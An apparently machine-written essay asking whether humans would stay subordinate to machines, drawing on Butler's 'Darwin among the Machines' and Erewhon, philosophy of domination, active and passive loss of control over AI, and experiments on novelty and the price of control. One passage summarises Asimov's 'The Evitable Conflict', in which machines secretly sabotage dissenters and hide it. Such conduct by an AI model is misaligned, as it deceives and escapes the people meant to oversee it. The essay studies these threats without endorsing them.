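# Would humans remain subservient to machines? Restlessness, dependence and the limits of technological control

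## What would it mean to be subservient to machines?

Subservience to machines is a lasting condition in which machines, or a system built around them, make the important decisions in human life and people cannot overrule them. In June 1863 Samuel Butler, an English writer then living in New Zealand, argued in a letter to a newspaper, *Darwin among the Machines*, that this condition had already begun. Later writers have disagreed about whether it could last. Some think people are too restless and too proud to stay under the control of their own inventions. Others answer that people can gradually lose control through economic and social reliance on machines, however they feel about it.

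The heads of several AI companies argued over a version of this question in November 2026. The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* that Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, had written that nobody should be okay with a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI had called the loss of all agency and control a terrible sales pitch, even if it came with a cure for cancer. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, replied that it was absurd to suggest he wanted any such surrender. One problem with the exchange is that "control", "dependence" and "handover" each cover several different things.

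### Dependence, subordination and domination

To depend on a thing is to need it so much that doing without it would cause serious harm or hardship. A heart pacemaker is one of the clearest examples. Grimm, Erdmann and colleagues (2024), in *Prognosis of pacing-dependent patients with cardiovascular implantable electronic devices*, studied 786 people with pacemakers or implanted defibrillators at a hospital in Marburg, Germany. To test for dependence, they turned the pacing down to 30 beats a minute for at least ten seconds, or paused it briefly, and checked whether the heart kept up at least 30 beats a minute by itself. In 130 patients, 17% of the group, it did not. On average, the device was pacing 98% of the beats in those patients' ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. These patients depend on a machine about as much as anyone can, but it controls only the timing of their heartbeats.

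Amodei drew a related distinction in his reply, which NDTV Profit quoted at length in *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*. He complained that people confuse AI governing the world with AI doing a particular job, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. A society could hand over many such jobs and come to depend heavily on machines while still deciding for itself what it wanted done.

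Subordination is a lasting condition in which other people, or a system, make the important decisions and those affected cannot overrule them. Suppose a shop uses a program to draw up the weekly rota. If an assistant who gets a bad shift can go to the manager, and the manager can change it, the program is a convenience. If the manager cannot change it, or does not know who could, and this goes on for months, the assistant is subordinate in that part of life to the program, or to whoever set it up.

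Programs like this are common. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six member countries about 15 kinds of management software, including tools that allocate work schedules. In the United States, 90% of managers said their firms used at least one. The average for France, Germany, Italy and Spain was 79%, and the figure for Japan was 40%. Among managers whose firms used the tools, 28% reported that it was unclear who was accountable when the software got something wrong, and 27% that they could not follow its logic. Both problems resemble that of the rota that nobody can appeal against. But the survey counted tools, some of them quite simple and not AI, and did not measure how often a person could reverse a tool's decision. Managers also said the software gave them more autonomy in their decisions, but the survey did not ask the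 workers whose schedules were being set.

Domination is different again, because it doesn't require any actual interference. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, defines it as having the power to interfere at will in another's choices. He traces the idea to Roman law, under which a slave was unfree however much latitude the master allowed. The usual illustration, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism*, is a well-meaning master who mostly leaves his slaves alone but could legally start whipping them tomorrow. A slave who learns to read the master's moods, and so keeps out of trouble, has a better life but no more freedom. Pettit's milder modern case is a worker who speaks out about politics at election time only by permission of an employer who could fire him for it.

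The kind master's slaves may settle most of their daily affairs themselves, so a person can be dominated without much day-to-day subordination. Whether that should trouble someone who is content is a moral question, separate from what the condition is. On the republican view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, the only ways to make a master less of a master are to curb his arbitrary power or to reduce his subjects' dependency on him. The pacemaker patient depends on a device but is nobody's subject. If the manufacturer could switch the device off whenever it liked, with no law or court in the way, the same dependence would give it power over the patient.

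Philosophers use these words in different ways. For Niko Kolodny, whose work Pettit is answering, subordination is a relation of inferiority between natural persons that exists only if they register it in some way. Nobody could be subordinate in that sense to a rota program, or even to a corporation. The dispute about machines requires the wider meaning, because one of the main worries is that people could lose control without noticing.

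### Who, or what, would be in charge

At least three arrangements could answer to the phrase "subservient to machines", and writers slide between them.

Machines might rule humans, with AI systems holding power themselves and using it against human wishes or regardless of them. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) uses "loss of control" for a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it, and calls the loss "active" when the systems behave in ways that undermine control. Drawing on the philosophy of power, Bales cautions in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that an AI takeover could disempower people in several distinct senses, the most radical of which would require extremely powerful AI. Under Pettit's definition, a dominating party must also be an agent that knows about its power, so a machine unaware of what it could do might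 ruin people's lives without strictly dominating them.

People might also rule others through software and robots that obey them. The danger then lies in who controls the machines. Amodei's post, as NDTV Profit printed it, mentions this danger too, and he says he has written against AI laboratories usurping power. The rulers would be masters, and the people they ruled would be subjects, in the old sense of those words. For those at the bottom, this might feel just like rule by machines, since a machine would refuse the loan or guard the gate in both cases, but there would be human rulers to overthrow.

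*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes how a competitive economy could slip out of human control without a coup. In its scenario, AI systems start with emails and administrative chores. As they make firms more efficient, firms rely on them more, and people who try to oversee them mostly find that business now moves too fast to follow. Firms eventually replace human managers with AI because keeping the humans would put them at an immediate disadvantage. Armies face the same pressure. AI then becomes like the electricity grid, which no country can switch off without immense damage. This is close to what the *International AI Safety Report* calls "passive" loss of control, in which people delegate important decisions to systems too opaque, complex or fast for anyone to supervise properly. Researchers also use the term "gradual disempowerment" for the incremental loss of human influence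 over the economy, culture and the state as machines replace people in them.

Most philosophers in Pettit's tradition think only agents can dominate, which would rule out domination by a system that nobody controls. Frank Lovett asks readers to imagine a country whose law permits slavery but which has no slaves. Later some arrive, and later still their masters free them. He argues that domination occurs only in the middle period, so the law made domination possible but did not itself dominate anyone. Gwilym David Blunt offers a counterexample, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* recounts both cases. In Blunt's, a legislator programs automatons to hold down one group in the name of another, makes them impossible to reprogram, and dies. The legislator can no longer act, the automatons are too simple to count as agents, and the favoured group neither wrote the rules nor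 controls the enforcers. If this is domination, the system must be doing the dominating. Blunt presented the case in 2015 as conceivable but not practicable in the near term. Subordination in the wider sense does not depend on resolving this disagreement, because a system can settle decisions and leave people unable to change them whether or not it counts as dominating them.

### Butler's letter

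Butler was living in the back country of Canterbury when *The Press* of Christchurch printed his letter on 13 June 1863, under the signature "Cellarius". Darwin's *Origin of Species* was less than four years old, and Butler applied it to machinery. He traced machines from the simple lever to the *Great Eastern*, the giant steamship of the day, and argued that they had developed far faster than anything in the animal or vegetable kingdoms. In his account, "subservience to the use of man" did for machines what natural selection did for animals. The rest of the letter argues that people are becoming subservient to machines in turn.

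Butler wrote that engineers were giving machines a self-regulating, self-acting power that would one day be to them what intellect had been to humanity, and that humans would then find themselves the inferior race. He did not expect machines to be cruel. He thought man would become to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man, and would probably be better off tame than in his present wild state. Elon Musk draws the same comparison in his long-standing forecast, quoted in The Straits Times, that superintelligent AI would leave humans "like pet Labradors". Butler hoped machines would treat people well out of need rather than good nature, since they would depend on people to feed them, mend them and help at the birth of their young, much as people depend on sheep.

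Butler thought the balance was already shifting, with people becoming "more subservient" to machines day by day. More of them tended engines like slaves, and more spent their whole working lives improving the machines. His stated remedy was a war to the death in which every machine of every sort would be destroyed. He argued that if anyone objected that this was impossible, the objection proved that the servitude had started and that people were "absolutely acquiescent" in it.

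Butler moves too quickly from dependence to servitude. A patient who cannot do without a pacemaker depends on it but is not its servant, and a country that cannot scrap its steam engines may still decide what they are for. To show servitude, Butler needs a premise about who makes the decisions. In the letter he says only that people tend machinery all day, which could just as well describe people working for a mill owner.

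His case for kind treatment also has a weakness, which he recognized. It holds only while machines cannot reproduce without human help. He granted that they might learn to, since human interest lay in that direction, but thought the day very remote. In 2026, according to The Straits Times, Anthropic stated in its stock-market filing that each version of its Claude model directly speeds up the development of the next, and that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September. Amodei has said that the company does not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models fully autonomously.

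### The extra limbs

Butler then argued against his own letter. According to his 1901 preface to *Erewhon*, a London paper called *The Reasoner* printed an enlarged version of the letter on 1 July 1865. Four weeks later *The Press* carried his *Lucubratio Ebria* (roughly "drunken night-work"), which criticised "a previous correspondent", Butler himself, for treating machines as living creatures and predicting their triumph.

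Machines, on this second view, are limbs that people have added to their bodies. The process began when an ape picked up a stick. The stick helped the ape stand upright, then served as a weapon and later as a lever, and body and mind developed together from there. A train is a foot that covers great distances and that five hundred people can own at once, and an umbrella is an organ for wet weather. If that is right, asking whether people will serve machines makes no more sense than asking whether they will serve their own legs.

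The article also complicates this cheerful picture, because extra limbs cost money. Butler jokes that the Rothschilds, the banking family, are the most astonishing organisms the world has seen, because a rich man has "a whole army of limbs" at his disposal while a poor man can barely leave his district. The extra-limbs theory is therefore compatible with some people ruling through machines, since the limbs may belong to someone else.

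Butler also remarked on restlessness. He thought that bees live in a civilisation that hardly changes because their bodies hardly change, whereas human beings keep adding new limbs in the form of machines and so can never settle into stable habits. In his view, human restlessness was largely a product of machinery. Machines may therefore sustain the restlessness that some people hope will protect them from machines.

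### The "Book of the Machines"

Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon* puts both views into one story. A traveller crosses a mountain range into a country that has banned nearly all advanced machinery, and learns that a single scholarly treatise led to the ban some centuries earlier. Three chapters, titled "The Book of the Machines", give the traveller's translation of the treatise.

The treatise is better reasoned than the letter of 1863. It locates the danger in the speed at which machines are turning into something else, and says outright that no existing machine is to be feared. It also drops the demand to destroy every machine, because people stripped of all tools and mechanical knowledge would die out within weeks. Unlike the letter, it explains how the servant becomes the master. In this account, machines serve in order to rule. They let people scrap a whole class of them, provided that something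 better replaces it, and they reward those who hasten their progress. They punish neglect, since anyone who uses inferior machines or fails to invent new ones falls behind his competitors and suffers for it, perhaps fatally. Machines cannot fight one another for survival as animals do, so they have human beings fight for them.

This mechanism would work even if machines had none of the intentions that the treatise attributes to them, because competition between people is enough to drive it. The passage is therefore a fair description of the system that nobody controls.

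The treatise next gives reasons not to worry. It argues that slaves with good masters are tolerably happy, and that most people will accept any arrangement that brings them better food and clothing at a lower price, without becoming jealous merely because another kind of being has a more glorious future. People will also grow accustomed to the change, because it will come too gradually to shock anyone's sense of what he is due, and the wishes of people and machines will never conflict sharply enough to start a fight.

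The author's answer to all this is short and hardly an argument. He says he has nothing in common with people who can reason that way. He would lose his self-respect and all his pleasure in life if he thought his descendants might take second place to another kind of being. He believes this feeling is so widespread that the country will resolve to halt mechanical progress and destroy every improvement of the last three hundred years.

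The only serious reply given is the theory of *Lucubratio Ebria*, that machines are limbs outside the body and that destroying them would be a kind of amputation. But the defender of machines also worries that life might become so easy that the human body withers, leaving only a mind attached to a mechanism.

The defender of machines loses the argument, and the Erewhonians destroy all the inventions of the previous 271 years. They settle on that figure after years of arguing over whether to spare a type of mangle used by washerwomen. Civil war follows between "machinists" and "anti-machinists". The traveller reports that it kills half the population before the anti-machinists win.

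The treatise contains both sides of the later dispute, and they are hard to reconcile. The passages on competition, cheap goods and custom explain how people could lose control while feeling mildly satisfied, but the remedy relies on a surge of wounded pride. If custom works as smoothly as the author says, nobody will ever feel the shock that is supposed to rouse them. Butler avoids this problem by having one eloquent book supply the shock early enough for the country to act, though acting still does ruinous damage.

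Butler may not have meant all of this seriously, though that doesn't settle whether his arguments are good. In a letter to Charles Darwin of 11 May 1872, he called the theory that machines would supplant humanity "obviously absurd" and said he had first developed it for mere fun. He had put it in the novel to show how plausible a bad argument from analogy can look. He was anxious at the time not to seem to be mocking Darwin, which may have influenced this explanation. He took the limb theory more seriously. In the 1901 preface, he traced a line of thought that he still believed "quite sound" to his second article on machines.

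The modern form of the restlessness argument is that people want novelty, challenge and control over their own lives too strongly to remain subordinate to machines permanently. Comfort might keep them compliant for a time, but eventually enough people would refuse or rebel, as the Erewhonians did.

The dependence argument is that economic and social reliance on machines can end human control even if nobody wants that result. People who don't use the machines fall behind, so each step toward greater reliance looks sensible to whoever takes it. By the time people object, going back may do more harm than they can bear. Proud and restless people would be no safer than anyone else, because they might never face a single decision they would have refused.

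## Why might restless people refuse lasting subordination?

The restlessness argument rests on the old observation that people who get what they want tend to go on wanting, and what they want next may have nothing to do with comfort. If so, a machine could not secure people's lasting obedience just by keeping them warm, fed and safe. Philosophers and novelists explain this restlessness quite differently, and the differences matter because some of the desires they describe could lead to rebellion, while others lead only to a new pastime.

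### Desire after comfort

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued in *Of the Difference of Manners*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), that a living person's mind can never be at rest. He thought that happiness is a continual movement of desire from one object to the next, and that people in general have a "restless desire of power after power" that ends only in death.

Hobbes thought many people could be content with moderate power, but they seek more because they cannot otherwise secure what they have. A ruler who removed this insecurity might therefore remove much of the striving. Hobbes adds that love of ease disposes people to obey a common power, as does the desire for knowledge, which requires leisure and someone else's protection. He expects trouble from needy, hardy people who dislike their present condition and from people who are ambitious for military command. A rich society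 run by machines might have few needy people but could still have plenty of ambitious ones.

Blaise Pascal, the French mathematician and religious writer, traced all human unhappiness to people's inability to stay quietly in their own room. In his *Pensées*, published in 1670 after his death, he argued that people at rest start to think about mortality and their own emptiness, and will go to sea or besiege a town to escape the thought. He gives the example of a man who gambles every day for a small stake. The man would be miserable if he were given the day's possible winnings each morning on condition that he not play, and bored if he played for nothing. Giving people everything they need would repeat the mistake of paying the gambler not to play. But Pascal also thought that chasing a boar could distract a man from the recent death of his only son. People who can be distracted like this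 need something to do, and it's not obvious that they need to govern themselves.

In *The World as Will and Idea* (1818), the German philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer wrote that life swings like a pendulum between the pain of lacking something and the boredom that follows when nothing is left to want. He thought boredom could drive people to the greatest excesses, just as famine could, which was why they demanded circuses as well as bread. But he also described trapped elephants that rage for days, then submit to the yoke once they see that raging is useless. He thought people likewise bear poverty or lameness calmly once they are certain that nothing can change it. Bored people may therefore accept subordination if it looks permanent.

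### The piano key

The narrator of Fyodor Dostoevsky's *Notes from Underground* (1864) objects to being managed at all, however well. He is a spiteful recluse arguing with people who believe that science will discover everyone's true interests and that everyone will then pursue them. He calls the resulting society a "Palace of Crystal", where tables like those of logarithms list every human action in advance. He says life there might be frightfully dull, but his deeper complaint is that nobody would really choose anything. He would not be surprised if, amid general prosperity, some gentleman with an ironical face proposed kicking the whole thing over so that people could live by their own foolish will again, and he is sure the gentleman would find followers.

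On this view, people value independent choice more than any benefit it brings, and will sometimes choose what harms them just to keep the right to do so. A man with nothing to do but sleep, eat cakes and have children would risk losing those comforts to prove that he is not a piano key, which sounds only when somebody presses it. Better calculation would not help planners control him, because if they could predict even his rebellion, he would go mad on purpose to be rid of reason.

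Providing for people more generously cannot answer this objection, because being provided for is part of what insults them. But *Notes from Underground* is poor evidence that people would revolt, since the underground man overthrows nothing. He argues with opponents he has made up, decides that "conscious inertia" is best, and swears that he does not believe a word he has written. He also concedes that if somebody could change his desires and show him something better, he would follow.

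### Struggle for its own sake

In *The End of History and the Last Man*, the American political scientist Fukuyama (1992) predicted that this mood would affect whole societies. He argued that liberal democracy might be the final form of human government, and then asked whether people could stand it. He borrowed Plato's word *thymos* for the part of the mind that wants recognition. Democracy offers recognition to people who want others to accept them as equals, but it offers less to those who want to be recognized as superior. Fukuyama wrote that if an earlier generation has already won the just cause, such people will fight against it "out of a certain boredom".

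His two main examples are the student revolt in Paris in 1968 and the cheering crowds of 1914. He describes the students as mostly the pampered children of a free and prosperous country, with no coherent idea of a better one, and says they brought down General de Gaulle. But the French political order survived the revolt, and de Gaulle's party won a large majority in the elections that June. He resigned only the following year, after losing a referendum.

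Fukuyama grants that the First World War had many causes, including the alliance system and reckless leaders, but adds that by 1914 much of the European public was fed up with the dullness of civilian life. If he is right, bored crowds were demanding that their own governments send them to war, where they would live under military discipline. Their restlessness would have made them more obedient. A machine government might be able to use such restlessness in the same way if it had an enemy for people to fight.

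Other writers have doubted the boredom itself. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in an interview quoted in Quillette's *Chaos at the End of History* (2024), said that ennui in a peaceful, affluent democracy should not rank high among our problems: "We should all have such ennui." *Did History End*, an assessment of Fukuyama's thesis, calls the prediction of boredom "savagely mistaken". But Fukuyama, in *Boredom at the End of History, Part I*, written before the American election of November 2024, presented the discontent of citizens in rich democracies as what he had foreseen. *In the Realm of the Last Man by Francis Fukuyama*, a Hindustan Times review of his memoir, objected that if every authoritarian reversal counts as a mere pause in history, the original thesis becomes difficult to disprove. The boredom claim carries a similar risk. Humiliation, lost income and dislike of particular policies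 also make people angry, and unless someone can separate these from boredom, almost any unrest will seem to confirm the claim.

### Four motives that writers run together

"Boredom" and "restlessness" cover at least four wishes: for novelty, challenge, recognition and self-direction. These wishes would cause problems for different kinds of machine rule.

People who want novelty would resent a monotonous social order, but they would have no particular objection to one that kept offering new music, places and company. It would make no difference to them whether a machine or a parliament made decisions such as setting the tax rate.

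A challenge has to be difficult and carry a real chance of failure. A system that did everything hard for people would frustrate anyone who wanted a challenge, but one that left them mountains to climb and businesses to build might not. Fukuyama doubts that such substitutes would satisfy the most ambitious people. He imagines bond traders sinking into the soft leather of their BMWs and knowing, in the back of their minds, that real warriors would despise them.

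The wish for recognition is most dangerous to people who rule others through obedient machines, because their subjects have somebody to resent. Hobbes observed that a gift too large to repay breeds secret hatred when it comes from an equal, but inclines people to love when it comes from someone they accept as a superior. By that reasoning, the owners of robots that fed everyone might get less gratitude than an AI system that people thought plainly greater than themselves. If nobody controlled the system, people would also find it harder to direct their resentment at the right target. Hobbes noticed that people who hate a tax take it out on the tax collector, the only cause they can see. Similarly, a worker given a bad rota by such a system would probably get angry at the shift manager.

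Self-direction is the wish to make a decision oneself, even if the decision turns out badly. It is the only one of the four that conflicts with subordination itself, so even a machine government that offered variety, challenge and respect would frustrate it. But it leads people to resist only if they notice that they are not deciding and care about the large decisions. Someone who freely chooses his dinner, his hobbies and his friends may feel that he runs his own life under a government he could never remove.

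### Three fictional rebels

In *The Machine Stops*, Forster (1909) imagines humanity living underground, each person alone in a cell where the Machine supplies food, air, music and conversation. Vashti, who lectures from her cell, is content. When she crosses the world to see her son Kuno, his room is exactly like hers, down to the buttons and the temperature. Kuno rebels because he wants to find his own way, rather than because life is monotonous, and Vashti cannot understand this wish. He could have applied for a permit to visit the surface, but he paces outside his room to strengthen his feeble body and then climbs up through an old ventilation shaft.

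The Machine's repair apparatus drags Kuno back, and his escape frees nobody. In the years that follow, the authorities abolish the respirators people need on the surface, a change for which Forster says people's minds were already prepared. Later the Machine begins to break down, and its users, whose bodies he calls "subservient", get used to each new fault. They never overthrow it. Their subordination ends only when the Machine stops, and nearly all of them die. In the last pages, as reprinted in HiLobrow's *The Machine Stops (10)* (2015), the silence alone kills thousands who had lived with the Machine's hum since birth, and only outcasts on the surface are left to begin again.

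In Arthur C. Clarke's novel *The City and the Stars* (1956), the sealed city of Diaspar has lasted a billion years. Its Central Computer stores the citizens and brings them back to life in turn. They dread the world outside and find excitement in simulated adventures that feel real. In the opening scene, Alvin spoils one of these adventures for his friends by trying to leave the cave where it takes place, which would never occur to them. Curiosity drives him more than any dislike of the computer. He gets out of the city, finds another human community, and brings the two back into contact.

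Alvin can do so because Diaspar's founders arranged for a few people without the usual fear to appear at very long intervals, in case the city ever needed to change. The Central Computer also helps him look for a way out. Khedron, whose official job is to upset the city's routine with pranks, is so alarmed by what Alvin starts that he has himself put back into storage to wait for quieter times. If the founders had not planned for someone like Alvin, Diaspar might have gone on as before, so his success is better evidence of their caution than of human restlessness.

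Isaac Asimov's short story "The Life and Times of Multivac" (1975) comes closest to a deliberate and successful revolt. Multivac, a giant computer, looks after the remaining humans through its robots. A small group resents this and talks about freedom without getting anywhere. One of them, a mathematician named Ronald Bakst, seems to go over to Multivac's side, and the others shun him. He uses the trust he has gained to get close to the machine and disable it. He wants humans to direct their own lives, and he succeeds because Multivac has a vulnerable centre that one skilled person can reach. When he tells his companions that they are free, they stare at him in silence, and he asks uncertainly whether this isn't what they wanted.

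Asimov imagined much less helpful machines 25 years earlier, in "The Evitable Conflict". In that story, the Machines that run the world economy detect that members of an opposition movement are disobeying their instructions. The Machines then make small, apparently accidental errors that damage the opponents' careers and companies. They hide this because people would be angry if they knew. The opponents never openly revolt, and most people never learn about the interference.

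### The argument in steps

The restlessness argument can now be put in numbered steps:

1. Comfort does not end desire.
2. Some of the desires that remain are for novelty, challenge, recognition or self-direction.
3. Lasting subordination to machines would frustrate these desires, however well the machines provided for people.
4. People whose desires it frustrated would become discontented with the subordination itself.
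5. Sooner or later, their discontent would produce a successful revolt.
6. Therefore, subordination to machines will not last.

The first step is plausible for many people, though Vashti is a reminder that it need not hold for everyone, and Hobbes gives a reason to think that security would make some of the others less restless. The second step is an empirical claim that experiments can partly test. They can show whether people will pay or suffer for novelty and control, but they can show little about how a person would feel after thirty years of being managed well.

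Step 3 is true of self-direction almost by definition. Whether it is true of the other wishes depends on what the machines do, since a capable ruler could supply variety, difficulty and praise. Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* depicts a government that goes further and shapes the desires themselves.

Step 4 is less certain than it looks. People may feel restless without knowing why, and blame their spouse or their boss. Or, like Schopenhauer's elephants, they may stop minding a system that seems impossible to change. They will become discontented with subordination only if they see that it exists and believe that it could change.

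The fifth step is the weakest. The underground man is deeply discontented but stays in his hole, and Kuno acts alone. To turn a grievance into a successful revolt, people must find one another, agree on a target, have some means of hurting it, and be able to keep everyone alive afterward. The last requirement gets harder to meet as dependence grows. If machines grow the food and run the hospitals, the rebels must take them over intact or replace them quickly, and many people who dislike the machines will side with them out of fear.

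The best argument for step 5 rests on the words "sooner or later". Suppose each generation has a 5% chance of overthrowing its machine rulers, regardless of what happened before. The chance that the rulers are still in place after 50 generations is 0.95 to the 50th power, or about 8%. Given enough time, restless people who kept trying would almost certainly overthrow them, even without being strong.

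But this argument holds only if the chance of success stays fairly steady. It might instead halve with each generation, from 5% to 2.5% and so on, because the rulers learn and people forget how to live without them. The chance that a revolt ever succeeds would then be only about 10%, however long people kept trying. These numbers are invented, but the chance also shrinks in Forster's story, where nobody else can borrow a respirator after Kuno's escape.

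Step 6 also does not follow from step 5. A revolt may remove one set of rulers but leave people ready to accept another, or to rebuild the old machine because they miss it. The silence that greets Bakst suggests this could happen. To end subordination in general, people would have to revolt successfully and then keep refusing to be ruled.

### When a restless minority is enough

A defender of the argument can reply that it doesn't require everyone to be restless. Most people in Diaspar are content, but Alvin still changes the city. Fukuyama thought modern democracy was stable partly because it leaves far fewer people unsatisfied than earlier societies did, but he still feared what the unsatisfied might do.

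A minority's power to resist depends on which jobs its members hold. Imagine a city of a million people in which a thousand refuse to cooperate. If the thousand are the technicians who keep the power stations running, they can bring the city to a halt in an afternoon. Their refusal will cause little disruption if they are poets and machines run the power stations. Rulers who need human soldiers, engineers or clerks are vulnerable to a few determined people in those jobs. As machines take over the jobs, the same number of rebels has less power, and rulers have less reason to bargain with them.

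The majority's attitude affects whether a revolt succeeds, too. A rebellious minority can win if the majority stands aside, or joins in once it sees the rulers falter. It will probably lose if most people think their comfort or their lives depend on the machines, because the rebels then face their neighbours as well as the rulers. Giving restless people somewhere to go can also weaken a revolt, since those who might have led it may be the first to leave.

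Finally, for a small revolt to work, there has to be something a few people can seize or break. Bakst could reach Multivac's vulnerable spot. But if humans had gradually lost control as thousands of firms used AI to keep up with their competitors, rebels could capture one company's machines and its customers could move to another company within a week.

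## What do experiments show about the wish for novelty and control?

The restlessness argument assumes that comfortable people keep wanting novelty, challenge, recognition or self-direction. Psychologists and economists have tested parts of this by offering people something new, or the right to decide for themselves, and measuring how much they give up to get it. The amount varies widely, from nothing for many people to a great deal for a minority.

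### Electric shocks in an empty room

*Just think* (Wilson, Reinhard and colleagues, 2014) reports 11 studies that recall Pascal's remark about people who cannot stay quietly in a room. Participants spent 6 to 15 minutes alone with nothing to do but think, and they typically did not enjoy it. In the best-known study, 55 undergraduates first tried several stimuli, including a mild electric shock, and about three-quarters said they would pay to avoid another shock. Each student then sat alone for 15 minutes. They were told to entertain themselves with their thoughts, but they could press a button to receive the shock again.

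*Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure* (Eder, Maas and colleagues, 2022) reports that 25 of the 55 people pressed the shock button at least once, including 71% of the men and 26% of the women. Most of them pressed it once or twice, but one person took 119 shocks and another took 190.

Wilson's team concluded that many people would rather hurt themselves than be left alone with their thoughts. Kieran Fox and colleagues disputed this in their commentary *Is thinking really aversive?*, pointing out that 57% never pressed the shock button and only 17% pressed it more than twice. (These percentages seem to be for the 42 students who had said they would pay to avoid the shock.) Since a shock lasts a second or two, nearly everyone spent nearly all of the 15 minutes just thinking.

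Eder and colleagues then repeated the experiment in Germany, in four versions with 254 volunteers. They adjusted the shock for each person until it was slightly painful. In the first version, people could choose between a familiar shock, a weaker one, a stronger one and one of random strength. Of the 70 participants, 62 shocked themselves, and most of them tried every kind, though anyone who only wanted a distraction could have used the weakest. In the third version, one button did nothing, and 88% of participants still shocked themselves. In the fourth, the researchers prompted some people with pleasant thoughts and others with unpleasant ones, which made no significant difference to how many shocked themselves.

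Eder and colleagues think the main motive was curiosity, but one piece of their evidence is weak. When they let people sample every shock beforehand, the share who later shocked themselves fell from 89% to 80%. They report this fall as statistically significant, but an ordinary comparison of two groups that small gives roughly a one-in-ten chance of seeing such a fall when there is no real difference. The timing is more persuasive, because in the two versions that recorded it, people pressed most often in the first few minutes.

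If boredom had been building up, people should have pressed the buttons more and more often. Instead, they seem to have been curious about what the buttons did and to have settled down once they found out. The experiment suggests that curiosity can outweigh pain without turning people against whoever is in charge, in this case the researchers who had supplied both the empty room and the buttons.

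### When someone takes a freedom away

The American psychologist Jack Brehm proposed in 1966 that people who feel a freedom is under threat will want to recover it. He called this urge reactance. He predicted that it would be stronger when the freedom matters more and when the threat is greater, but that it could arise only if people believe they had the freedom.

In an early test, Brehm and his colleagues asked students to rate several records and promised some of them that they could choose one to keep. The researchers later said that the record each student had ranked third had not arrived. Students who had expected to choose now liked the missing record more than before. A similar effect appeared outside the laboratory after Miami banned detergents containing phosphates in the early 1970s. Michael Mazis, a marketing researcher, found that shoppers in Miami rated those detergents as more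 effective than did shoppers in Tampa, where the detergents were still on sale.

In a 2013 meta-analysis, Stephen Rains pooled 20 studies of reactance with nearly 5,000 participants. The data best fitted a model in which reactance is a mixture of anger and arguing back, so closely linked that researchers should treat them as one response. Most of this research concerns persuasive messages, such as health campaigns that tell people what to do. It is good evidence that people react against pressure, but silently disagreeing with a message is very different from joining a revolt.

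Reactance may also fade once a restriction looks final. In *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (2012), Kristin Laurin, Aaron Kay and Gavan Fitzsimons asked people for their views on lower speed limits in cities. They told some participants that the limits were definitely coming, and others that the limits would probably come but might still fail. Compared with people who were told nothing about whether the limits would take effect, those told that the limits might fail were more hostile to them, and those told that the limits were certain were more favourable. Schopenhauer's elephants similarly stopped raging once they saw that it was useless.

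Reactance to machines should be strongest while people remember making a decision themselves and think they could regain control of it. It would be weaker among their grandchildren, who may never have made that decision. A series of small losses could also fail to provoke reactance if none was large enough for people to notice a threat.

### Measuring the price of control

People often insist on doing a job themselves because they wrongly think they are better at it. To show that people value control for its own sake, an experimenter has to account for this overconfidence.

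Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, did this with a quiz. An earlier version of the paper, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012), describes the procedure in detail. Participants, mostly students at the University of Delaware, spent 15 seconds looking at each of 20 logic questions, ten from their own quiz and ten from an anonymous partner's. They estimated the chance that they, or the partner, would answer each one correctly, and they could earn money by estimating honestly. They learned only afterwards that they would also be placing bets. In each bet, they chose whether to win $20 if they got one of their own questions right or if the partner got a different question right.

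Suppose a woman puts her own chance of answering correctly at 40% and her partner's at 50%. If she bets on herself anyway, she gives up a 10% chance of $20, which is worth $2. Overconfidence can't explain this choice, because her estimates already include it. The researchers repeated the choice with different pairs of questions to find roughly how much each person would give up before switching to the partner, an amount called the control premium.

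Given their stated beliefs, participants would have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time if they had cared only about money. They did so 64.9% of the time. On average, they were willing to give up 8% to 15% of their expected earnings from the bets. The 2012 version reports a smaller gap, 59.9% against 56.3%, but the same estimate of how much participants would give up.

The estimate is a range because a few choices can only bracket a person's switching point. Under the stricter of two rules, which assigns no premium to anyone who never took a bet they thought was worse, 45 of 69 people had a premium of zero. Another six would pay to avoid relying on themselves. The remaining 18 gave up an average of $3.02, more than a third of the roughly $8 a typical bet was worth, so the 8% average comes from a minority. The restlessness argument requires only a determined minority, and this is some evidence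 that one exists, although giving up a few dollars takes far less determination than rebelling.

Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz measured something closer to authority in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014). In their experiment, a principal could choose a project or delegate the choice to an agent whose interests partly differed. The principal stated the minimum effort the agent would have to make for delegating to be worthwhile. At that level of effort, the principal should be indifferent between deciding and delegating.

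The researchers then turned each option into a lottery with the same prizes and odds but no decision attached, and asked the principals to value both. If the right to decide had no value in itself, they should have valued the two lotteries equally. On average, they valued the delegation lottery about 17% more, which means they had required that much extra before they would give up the decision.

A premium of this kind implies a point at which people should hand over. Imagine someone who expects to earn 90 by managing her own savings, while a program would earn her 100. If she keeps the job, she gives up 10 of the 100, or 10%, for control. If 10% is the most she is willing to give up, she should hand over as soon as she expects the program to earn more than 100. In general, a person with a premium of *c* should keep control only while

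own expected return ≥ (1 − *c*) × the machine's expected return.

Suppose the program starts out as good as she is and improves by 5% a year relative to her. With a premium of 10%, she holds out for a little over two years, while someone with a premium of 40% holds out for about ten and a half. Both eventually give in if the program keeps improving and their premiums stay the same.

The quiz results are consistent with this. People bet on themselves much more often than their beliefs justified when the two chances differed by less than 10 percentage points, but they almost always took the better bet when the gap was more than 20 points.

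The premium people will pay to keep control might change. Someone whose machines have already made her rich may care less about further gains and more about deciding for herself. There may also be some decisions that people won't give up for any amount of money. She might let a program manage her savings for an extra 10% but still refuse to let it choose her husband.

### Avoiding algorithms and preferring them

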